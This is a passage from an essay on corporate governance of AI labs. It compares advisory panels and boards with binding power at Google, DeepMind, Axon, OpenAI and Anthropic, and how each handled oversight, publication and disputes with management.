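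The panelists may still have felt the pressure that Mallaby describes. But readers did not have to guess at their motives, because they could check much of the criticism against the security audits and expert reviews published with it. The panel was also right to worry about Alphabet, whatever its reasons for raising the subject.

### A council that lasted nine days

Google announced its council on 26 March 2019 to advise on hard cases under its AI principles, such as face recognition. In *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, Walker (2019) named eight members, including a philosopher, a former American diplomat, the head of a drone company and Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. The council was to meet four times that year.

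Time reported that within a week one person had declined to serve and Google employees had petitioned against another, James. Inquirer Technology's *Google disbands artificial intelligence ethics board* (2019) adds that the drone executive's appointment revived worries about military uses of AI, a year after the protests over Project Maven. Google ended the council on 4 April, apparently before it had met.

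Google had said it wanted diverse perspectives, and a council acceptable to all its employees would probably have left out views that many Americans hold. The objectors thought that giving someone a seat meant Google approved of that person's opinions. Google had not said which projects the council would see or whether the company would have to respond to its advice, so both sides had little to judge except the list of names.

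A company could avoid some of this trouble by letting others choose the members. DeepMind Health's panel called its own selection "ad hoc" and asked for ideas, but in 2018 it accepted an arrangement that gave DeepMind the final say on new reviewers. The panel also agreed to give DeepMind at least five working days' notice before publishing anything outside the annual report. These concessions were modest, but they made the panel less independent of the company it was reviewing.

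### Axon's board and the Taser drone

Axon's board worked for about four years with staff from the Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school. Board members saw products Axon was considering as well as those it sold. According to the Policing Project's *Axon AI ethics Board*, the board published a report on face recognition in June 2019, and Axon agreed not to develop face matching for its body cameras "given the current state of the technology".

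The board later spent more than a year considering a proposal to arm a drone with a Taser, for use where a police officer might otherwise fire a gun. It voted 8–4 against even a small trial. The members knew Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also specified the controls a responsible trial would need and began writing a public report.

On 2 June 2022, less than ten days after a gunman attacked a primary school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced a much bigger plan to stop mass shootings by stationing Taser drones in schools and other public places, with constant camera surveillance. The board had never considered this use. The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) quotes Barry Friedman, who had chaired the board, as saying he "begged" the chief executive, Rick Smith, to consult it first, as its operating principles required.

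Four days later, nine members resigned. They wrote in the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) that they had joined knowing they were "advisory only" and that Axon had rejected their advice before. This time Axon had not waited for it. The company halted the project. One of the nine, Miles Brundage, left OpenAI two years later over its constraints on publishing.

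Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* reports that Smith regretted that the members had left before Axon could address their technical questions. Axon estimated that police could probably have used a drone instead of lethal force in 57 per cent of the fatal shootings in a Washington Post database, though it didn't share the analysis with The Markup. Four board members had supported a trial. If the drone would save lives, it is not obvious that a majority of 12 unelected experts should be able to stop it. That is a fair reason to let such boards only advise, but it does not excuse Axon for announcing the plan without asking the board.

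In 2023 Axon said it was still exploring the idea despite the pause, and it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian drone maker. The Markup found that the old board's reports had apparently been removed from Axon's website. Axon had a new advisory council, led by one of its own executive vice presidents, but had posted none of that council's reports on the site. The former board members kept publishing through the Policing Project, which Axon does not control, and released a report on the drones there in January 2023.

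### What a panel for show would look like

A company that wanted a panel only to improve its own reputation would appoint impressive people and publicize their appointment. It would show them finished products, when objections come too late to matter much, and edit what they wrote. The panel would find faults that were easy to correct. If the company ignored the panel's advice on something important, the members would stay, or leave without explaining why.

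DeepMind Health's panel does not fit this description well, because DeepMind let it commission a security audit and legal advice and could not stop it from publishing the results. Research Professional News says that DeepMind set up the panel in response to concerns about the Royal Free data, whereas DeepMind (2017) says it invited the reviewers long before any criticism. DeepMind announced the panel in February 2016, and *New Scientist* criticised the data agreement that April, which supports DeepMind's account. But the Science Media Centre dates the invitations to June. Huppert says that DeepMind expected criticism when it entered healthcare and wanted to show that it deserved trust, so reputation was part of the reason for the panel from the start.

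The panel also cost little for a company of Alphabet's size, and neither annual report records DeepMind giving up a product on its advice. Axon did give up a product on its board's advice when it dropped face matching in 2019, though a cynic could say that it won praise for dropping technology that was not yet good enough to sell. In December 2025 Axon began testing face recognition with police in Edmonton, Canada. Smith calls the test "early-stage field research", while Friedman told the Associated Press (in a story carried by the Daily Herald) that Axon was moving ahead without enough public debate, testing and expert vetting. The board's advice had restrained Axon for about six years, but Axon was free to set it aside at any time.

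The charge also overlooks that a panel can serve a company's reputation and still restrain the company. Advisers cannot forbid anything, so they restrain a company mainly through its fear of looking bad. Axon went ahead after the private 8–4 vote but stopped when nine members publicly resigned. But members can resign only once, and the company can then appoint quieter ones. Ryan Calo, a law professor and one of the nine, told The Markup that ethics is good but "law needs to be a backstop".

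A company has a reason to listen to its ethics panel if its reputation depends on how it treats the panel's advice, but not if it gets credit merely for having a panel.

### The right to publish and the right to see

A panel's right to publish gives the company a reason not to ignore its advice, because outsiders can compare the advice with what the company did next. If Axon's board had been unable to speak publicly, the public would have heard about a drone that might save children, but not that the board had studied a more limited version for a year and advised against it.

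A panel with the right to see unpublished work can warn a company before it has built a product and promised it to customers, when the design is much easier to change. A panel that sees only released products can add little to what a good journalist might write, even if it is free to publish. If it sees everything but must keep quiet, its role is like that of a private consultant. Access also helps little if panel members cannot interpret what they see. Quartz reported in 2017 that members of DeepMind Health's panel did not seem entirely sure how the company used AI on health data, despite their special access to its systems and staff.

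The two rights can conflict. Huppert and his colleagues were free to speak because they had signed no confidentiality agreements. DeepMind Health could still tell them about its own work, but nobody could tell them about matters at Alphabet that required such agreements, and the greatest threat to DeepMind's promises lay at the Alphabet level.

This problem would be worse for an AI lab that asked a panel to review the research it withholds, because the lab could not safely show a working attack to people who were free to publish it. A workable compromise would be to require members to keep dangerous details secret but guarantee their right to publish their advice. METR's terms at Anthropic are similar. They allow some redactions but let METR disclose whether the redactions affected its findings.

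Suppose a lab withholds 20 papers in a year, citing the risk of misuse. The panel reads them all and agrees that 11 should be withheld. It advises the lab to publish the other nine, and the lab publishes two. Without helping an attacker, the panel could release those four numbers and say how many of the seven papers withheld against its advice reflected badly on the lab's products. If six of them did, the lab would need to explain why it withheld them.

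AI labs have continued to appoint advisers on particular subjects. In August 2025, Anthropic formed a council on national security and the public sector. That October, OpenAI named eight experts to a council on well-being and AI, but said it remained responsible for its own decisions. Outsiders can judge the effect of such councils only if they know what the members advised. For instance, if Anthropic's council gave an opinion on the Pentagon's demands in February 2026, publishing it would show whether the company's refusal followed or went against the advice of people who knew the military well.

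## Boards with the power to decide

Mike Bracken, one of DeepMind Health's nine reviewers, wanted more than the freedom to publish advice. According to Hodson, he asked Mustafa Suleyman to give the reviewers the powers of non-executive directors, who sit on a company's board but don't manage it, and Suleyman scoffed at the idea. DeepMind said it had no recollection of the exchange. Bracken quit in December 2017 because he thought the panel was more for show than for oversight.

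Bracken was asking for decision rights. A board with decision rights can block, require or reverse a company's action.

### What makes a board's vote binding

A lab's managers can ignore a safety committee's vote to hold back a new model unless the company's charter or a contract makes the vote binding. A chief executive who appoints the committee can replace its members and ask for another vote. If nobody tells the committee about the worst test result, it might not vote against the release.

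A parent company can also undo a binding vote in the same ways it can escape a promise made in a sale. To prevent this, the founders need terms the parent cannot change alone, such as a special share whose holder must agree to any amendment.

Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to Design an AI Ethics Board*, divide the design of such a board into five choices:

- **Responsibilities.** The board might oversee model releases and publications, review how the company manages risk, interpret its ethical principles or hear from whistleblowers.
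- **Legal structure.** It can sit inside the company, for instance as a committee of directors, or outside it as a separate organisation.
- **Members.** Someone has to decide who joins, how members are chosen and who can remove them.
- **Decisions.** The board needs a voting rule, and the company has to settle whether the result is binding.
- **Resources.** It needs money, staff time and access to information.

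A board that is a separate organisation is harder for a company to overrule, but it has more trouble learning what the company is doing. A board's binding power can also be narrow. Meta's Oversight Board, which Meta funds through a trust, reviews decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta has promised to obey its rulings on particular posts but can reject its advice on general policy.

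Binding votes also make a board's mistakes more harmful. A company can disregard advisers who are too timid or have misunderstood the technology, but a board with a veto could keep a useful medicine or security tool from the public for years.

### DeepMind's board for artificial general intelligence

The best-known early attempt to give an AI board real power came with Google's purchase of DeepMind in 2014. Jaan Tallinn, an early DeepMind investor, told The Guardian that, as far as he knew, Google had not made the best financial offer. He said DeepMind chose Google partly because it promised a neutral board to oversee the lab's work on ethics and safety. The founders also obtained the promise about military uses.

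The Ethics and Safety Review Agreement reportedly put this board in charge of any AGI that DeepMind might build. Hodson cites a source who said the arrangement had solid legal backing and would stop Google from taking over the technology unilaterally. On paper, DeepMind had dealt with the problem of a parent company that can overrule its subsidiary.

But the power depended on an event that might be decades away, and nobody has published how the parties would have recognised it. Until then, Google could use DeepMind's other work, including in products, and reorganise DeepMind's staff. Another source told Hodson that all three DeepMind founders sat on the board. They knew the technology well, but they also worked for the company they were supposed to restrain.

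The public could not judge any of this. It learned of the board only because someone told the news site The Information. For three years The Guardian asked who the members were, what they discussed and whether they had met. It got one answer on the record, in January 2016, when Hassabis said that DeepMind had convened the board and that it was "progressing very well". He said the board's purpose at that stage was to educate its members, and that nothing major had happened that would warrant an announcement.

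By then the board had held its only meeting, in August 2015 at SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. Musk and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, were among those who heard DeepMind's plans. That December, Musk helped found OpenAI as a rival to Google, and Hoffman was one of its donors. Hassabis was angry because he had invited them in good faith and believed they had used what they heard against him. Musk had long feared that one large corporation would control AI, so a private meeting about a Google-owned company was unlikely to reassure him.

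The meeting exposed a difficulty in choosing members. People who understand AI well enough to oversee a lab can often start or fund a competing one, and a board cannot do its job if the lab is afraid to tell it anything. A lab could require members to give up interests in rivals and wait some years before joining one. It could also appoint people from other fields, as DeepMind's spokesperson was still promising to do in 2017, but they would need more help to understand what they saw.

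Nick Bostrom defended the silence about the board, telling The Guardian that doing the job well mattered more than doing it quickly, since the board was meant for long-term problems. That is a fair reason for slow progress, but it does not explain why DeepMind would not name the members or confirm a meeting, since neither disclosure would have helped anyone build or misuse AI. Hassabis gave his optimistic answer a month after two people at the meeting had helped launch a competitor.

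### Three, three and three

DeepMind's leaders then tried to turn the lab into a partly independent company with nine directors: three from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three from neither. A decision would need five votes, so if DeepMind and Alphabet disagreed, either side would need two of the three independent directors to win. Unlike the 2014 board, this one would have governed the lab from the start instead of waiting for AGI.

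The board's power to decide would have depended largely on who chose the independent directors and who paid for the lab. DeepMind lost £282 million in 2017, when it spent £200 million on staff, according to Hodson. It earned £54 million that year by billing other Alphabet companies. A lab in that position can hold a majority of votes and still have to do what its funder wants. Alphabet would have been funding a company that it could not direct and that was developing what might become Alphabet's most valuable technology.

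Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, refused to let DeepMind leave, and the talks ended in 2021 without an agreement. DeepMind's founders had already sold the lab to the company, so they needed Alphabet's consent to create a board that could overrule it.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI's non-profit controlled the business that sold ChatGPT, and its directors chose their own successors. The board had no parent company above it, and Microsoft had no seat on it despite having invested billions of dollars. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive, writing that he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

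OpenAI's directors had the legal power to remove Sam Altman as chief executive, but he returned five days later. After the removal, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, resigned in protest, and Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to join them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, including Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the removal and now regretted it. Many employees also had money at stake, because OpenAI had been arranging a sale of staff shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. When Altman returned, three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

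The directors lacked information as well as support. Helen Toner, one of the four, later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter and that Altman had given it inaccurate information about safety processes. Sutskever testified that he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo about Altman's conduct. Directors who learn about their chief executive's conduct from a secret memo have had little chance to question him earlier and will find it hard to check the memo's claims.

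The directors also gave the public and the staff almost no explanation. They may have feared a lawsuit or wanted to protect the people who had spoken to them, but employees had to choose between a popular leader and an accusation without details. A full account might have kept more staff on the board's side, or the share sale and Microsoft's offer might have decided the matter anyway.

The board won some concessions. Altman and Brockman gave up their seats for the time being, and a law firm investigated the dismissal. The firm concluded in March 2024 that the board had acted within its discretion, that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not a concern about product safety, and that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Altman then rejoined the board.

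Altman's earlier rebuke of Toner over her safety paper also put pressure on a director who could vote to dismiss him as chief executive.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

In May 2024 OpenAI created a Safety and Security Committee of its board, with Altman as a member. He left it that September, when OpenAI made the committee independent of management. Its chair was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. OpenAI's leaders would brief the committee on safety tests of major models, and the committee could delay a release until they had dealt with its concerns.

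The committee became harder to abolish in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who could have challenged the change, obtained conditions before letting it proceed. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove the business's directors. The committee belongs to the foundation and can require safeguards or halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own thresholds. Kolter sits on the foundation's board but is only an observer on the business's board.

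These conditions address several weaknesses of the earlier arrangement. The chief executive no longer sits on the committee that judges his products, and state officials have a reason to object if OpenAI weakens the committee. But most of the foundation's directors also became directors of the business it supervises, so the two boards are largely the same people. The committee also depends on managers for much of its information, although outside assessors have begun to provide some as well.

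The committee's record is difficult to assess. In November 2025 Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether it had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings were confidential. When a model is released late, outsiders cannot tell whether the committee delayed it, managers were cautious or engineers had not finished. OpenAI could publish how many releases the committee delayed, perhaps a year later, without describing any dangerous ability.

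### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to choose most of the company's directors. The trustees hold no equity in the company, serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. The trust is meant to provide a check on how the company develops and deploys AI, as Anthropic (2026) put it when Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined the trust in July.

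The trust holds a special class of shares that pay nothing but carry the right to elect and remove a majority of the board. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public, also describes a single share for its seven co-founders. That share carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the directors the trust does not choose. Ordinary investors therefore cannot outvote the founders, and neither group can simply replace the directors the trust elects.

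The trust's majority has a catch, however. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese news story based on TechCrunch's reporting, explains that one of the trust's four directors is a "designated" director. If the trust names someone to that seat, or removes that person without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the decision to a vote of employees. The seven seats then divide as follows:

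| Seats | Who elects the director | Who can object |
|---|---|---|
| Three | The trust | Nobody, under the reported terms |
| One, the "designated" seat | The trust | The nominating committee, which can send the choice to employees |
| Three | Shareholders, with 50.1 per cent of votes held by the founders | Nobody, if the founders agree among themselves |

With three of seven seats, the trust lacks a majority, so the disputed fourth seat decides whether it controls the board. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder, sits on the nominating committee, which can challenge the trust. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story, notes that stock-exchange rules usually require independent directors on that committee, but that Anthropic is exempt because the trust's power makes Anthropic a "controlled company".

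Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. OpenAI's staff did something similar in 2023 without a formal vote, whereas Anthropic has given its staff a defined procedure. The procedure may prevent a sudden collapse, and it protects the company from trustees who act foolishly. But many of the employees who would vote also own ordinary shares, and they could lose a great deal of money if the trust installed a director who would slow the company down.

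The trust has already given up part of its power by leaving its fourth, deciding seat empty for five months. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) listed three sitting directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Jay Kreps had resigned from the fourth trust seat in May, and the trust had still not replaced him in late October. Under the rules in force at the start of that month, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would normally have broken a tie, so the trust's side would have lost if the directors had split according to who elected them. They may never have voted that way, since the trust's directors do not have to agree with one another.

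The trustees can also use their influence before a vote. Anthropic has to notify them before it takes some actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, which gives their directors time to object. The trustees also advise the company's leaders on major decisions, especially about AI's risks and effects on society, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026).

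In October the four trustees were Bernanke and Stubbs, along with a global health executive and the head of a national security think tank. Mowshowitz regards the trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body. One advantage of these trustees is that none is likely to leave and found a competing lab, as Musk did. But they may have to rely on Anthropic's own researchers to tell them which technical risks are serious.

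Trustees' independence from the company can also weaken over time. Kahn reports that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California judge, left the trust in August to become an Anthropic executive. Nothing suggests that he had been lenient in the hope of a job, but a rule that trustees must wait two years before working for the company would remove that temptation for others.

Until shortly before the share sale, outsiders could not read the agreements behind the trust. In early October, loops found that neither the trust agreement nor a related voting agreement was public, and guessed that a large majority of shareholders could dissolve the trust. On 22 October, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal story, still described the trust as opaque and its terms as undisclosed. Four days later, the company had to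 explain its governance to investors in its filing. Securities law required this disclosure to protect investors, but the public had an equally good reason to want the information.

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, so the trust has not yet had time to build up a record at a listed company. Shareholders cannot easily vote out the directors, and Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation helps protect the board from lawsuits if it puts safety ahead of profit. Pressure is more likely to come through the share price, which affects what employees earn and how cheaply the company can raise money. The hardest case for the trust would be a decision that improved safety but lowered employees' earnings and made it more expensive to raise money.

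### Turner's review body

Alex Turner, the researcher who left Google DeepMind over its Pentagon contract, designed a review body for a company whose leaders would not accept a veto. His March 2026 proposal covered contracts for AI and cloud services. Google's chief scientist would appoint the body's seven members, including two from the cloud division, which sells the services. Members would step aside only from deals they had worked on themselves. The body could delay a contract by no more than ten days, and lawyers would keep its discussions confidential.

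The body would advise the chief scientist and the chief executive in private. They could overrule it, but each time they did would appear in a yearly report to all of the company's AI employees. To abolish it, they would have to give notice and disclose any breaches it had found that the company had not yet fixed. Google had quietly dropped its 2018 exclusions, and Turner wanted to make a repeat impossible.

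He also included terms he expected to lose, because he thought Google's negotiators would insist on removing something and preferred that they remove a part the rest did not depend on. One of these terms would have let a large majority of the body take a dispute to Alphabet's directors.

This arrangement falls between advice and a veto. The executives keep the final decision, but employees find out when the executives have ignored a warning, and a report that goes to thousands of people will probably reach a newspaper. The timing is a weakness. If the company overruled the body in February and reported it in December, the customer could have been using the technology for most of a year. A notice within a month would be more useful to employees who wanted to object.

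The proposal also relied on one person to be reasonable long enough to appoint good members. Turner had Jeff Dean in mind and suggested over lunch that Dean lead the body, but he did not take up the idea. Dean left Google in August, so if Google had adopted the plan in the spring, a new chief scientist would have inherited it within months.

### Whether to trust people or structures

Hassabis spent years trying to build a board that could restrain Google, but came to think that any such board "probably wouldn't do the right thing when it came to the crunch". He concluded that it was better to build trust with the people in charge and take part in their decisions.

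OpenAI's experience in 2023 partly supports his view. Its directors had more legal power than DeepMind's ever did, but they backed down within a week. A crisis may also need fast decisions from someone who knows the technology and the people, before a board of outsiders can gather the information it needs.

Turner replies that a trusted executive faces the same pressure under worse conditions. The executive usually owns shares, works every day with the people he would have to oppose, and thinks of himself as someone who does good through the company. He also acts in private, so nobody can tell whether he resisted. Turner notes that Hassabis came to prefer personal trust only after Google had refused him a board. Turner also asks what Hassabis has achieved by having a say inside Google, given that its classified agreement with the Pentagon contained no binding limits on the uses its staff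 had objected to.

Hassabis may have prevented something worse, and Google did stop bidding for a drone contract after an ethics review. Outsiders cannot tell whether he had any influence in either case, which is much of Turner's complaint.

A simple calculation helps show where they disagree. Suppose a trusted executive has a 70 per cent chance of standing firm in a crisis. A board of three equally reliable members, judging independently and deciding by majority, would stand firm 78 per cent of the time. In a crisis severe enough to cut each person's chance to 40 per cent, the board would stand firm only 35 per cent of the time, which is worse than the executive alone. Hassabis's pessimism makes sense if pressure makes most people give way. Real directors also face the same threats at once, from the same staff and investors, so adding more of them helps less than these figures suggest.

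Turner's case is stronger on visibility, which the calculation doesn't include. An executive may give way at a meeting without leaving a trace, but when OpenAI's directors gave way, the public saw it and the company had to change its board.

Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms in February is evidence for both views. Dario Amodei stood firm although it was costly, as Hassabis would hope of a trusted leader. Anthropic's structure also shielded him from investors better than Google's shields Hassabis. Turner concludes that some people keep their commitments under pressure, but that society cannot count on it.

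### Who decides which research to publish

A company's board has authority over almost everything the company does, so its directors can order managers to publish a paper or withhold it. OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's trust can therefore influence publication through the directors they choose. The powers written specifically for safety bodies mostly cover matters other than publication.

| Body | Its power closest to publication | What outsiders would notice |
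|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's 2014 ethics board | Control of AGI, if DeepMind built it | Nothing, since DeepMind would not confirm that it had met |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Halting the release of a model | A late release, without the reason |
| Anthropic's trust | Choosing directors, and early notice of some transfers of models | A change of directors |
| Turner's review body | Advice on contracts | Nothing directly, though staff would get a yearly report |

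These powers overlap with publication most when a lab releases a model's weights. A committee that can halt a release can presumably stop a lab from posting a model for download. When OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in 2025, it reported that its Safety Advisory Group, a body of its own staff, had reviewed tests of how far attackers could misuse the model. It did not make public what its directors had asked.

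Managers well below the board decide whether ordinary papers are published. Hodson found in 2019 that some DeepMind researchers had to get through layers of internal approval before they could submit work to a conference. DeepMind formally had an ethics board at the time, but it was responsible for a technology that did not exist, and colleagues and managers were the ones delaying the papers. An economist at OpenAI whose unflattering study stalls in review is in much the same position. The directors could overrule the reviewers, but only if somebody told them about the study.

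Anthropic's listing makes part of its trust's work easier to follow. American listed companies generally have four business days to report that a director has joined or left, and they must describe the disagreement if a director resigns over one. Investors would therefore learn quickly if the trust removed a director. The company would not have to report a board decision to withhold a paper unless the decision was important enough to investors to require disclosure.

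Schuett and colleagues list publications and whistleblowing among a board's possible responsibilities, and a lab could combine the two. If managers blocked a researcher's paper, the researcher could appeal to a committee of directors who do not work for the company. The committee would read the paper, hear the reason for withholding it and make a binding decision. Once a year it would publish the number of appeals, how many it had upheld and whether the managers had complied.
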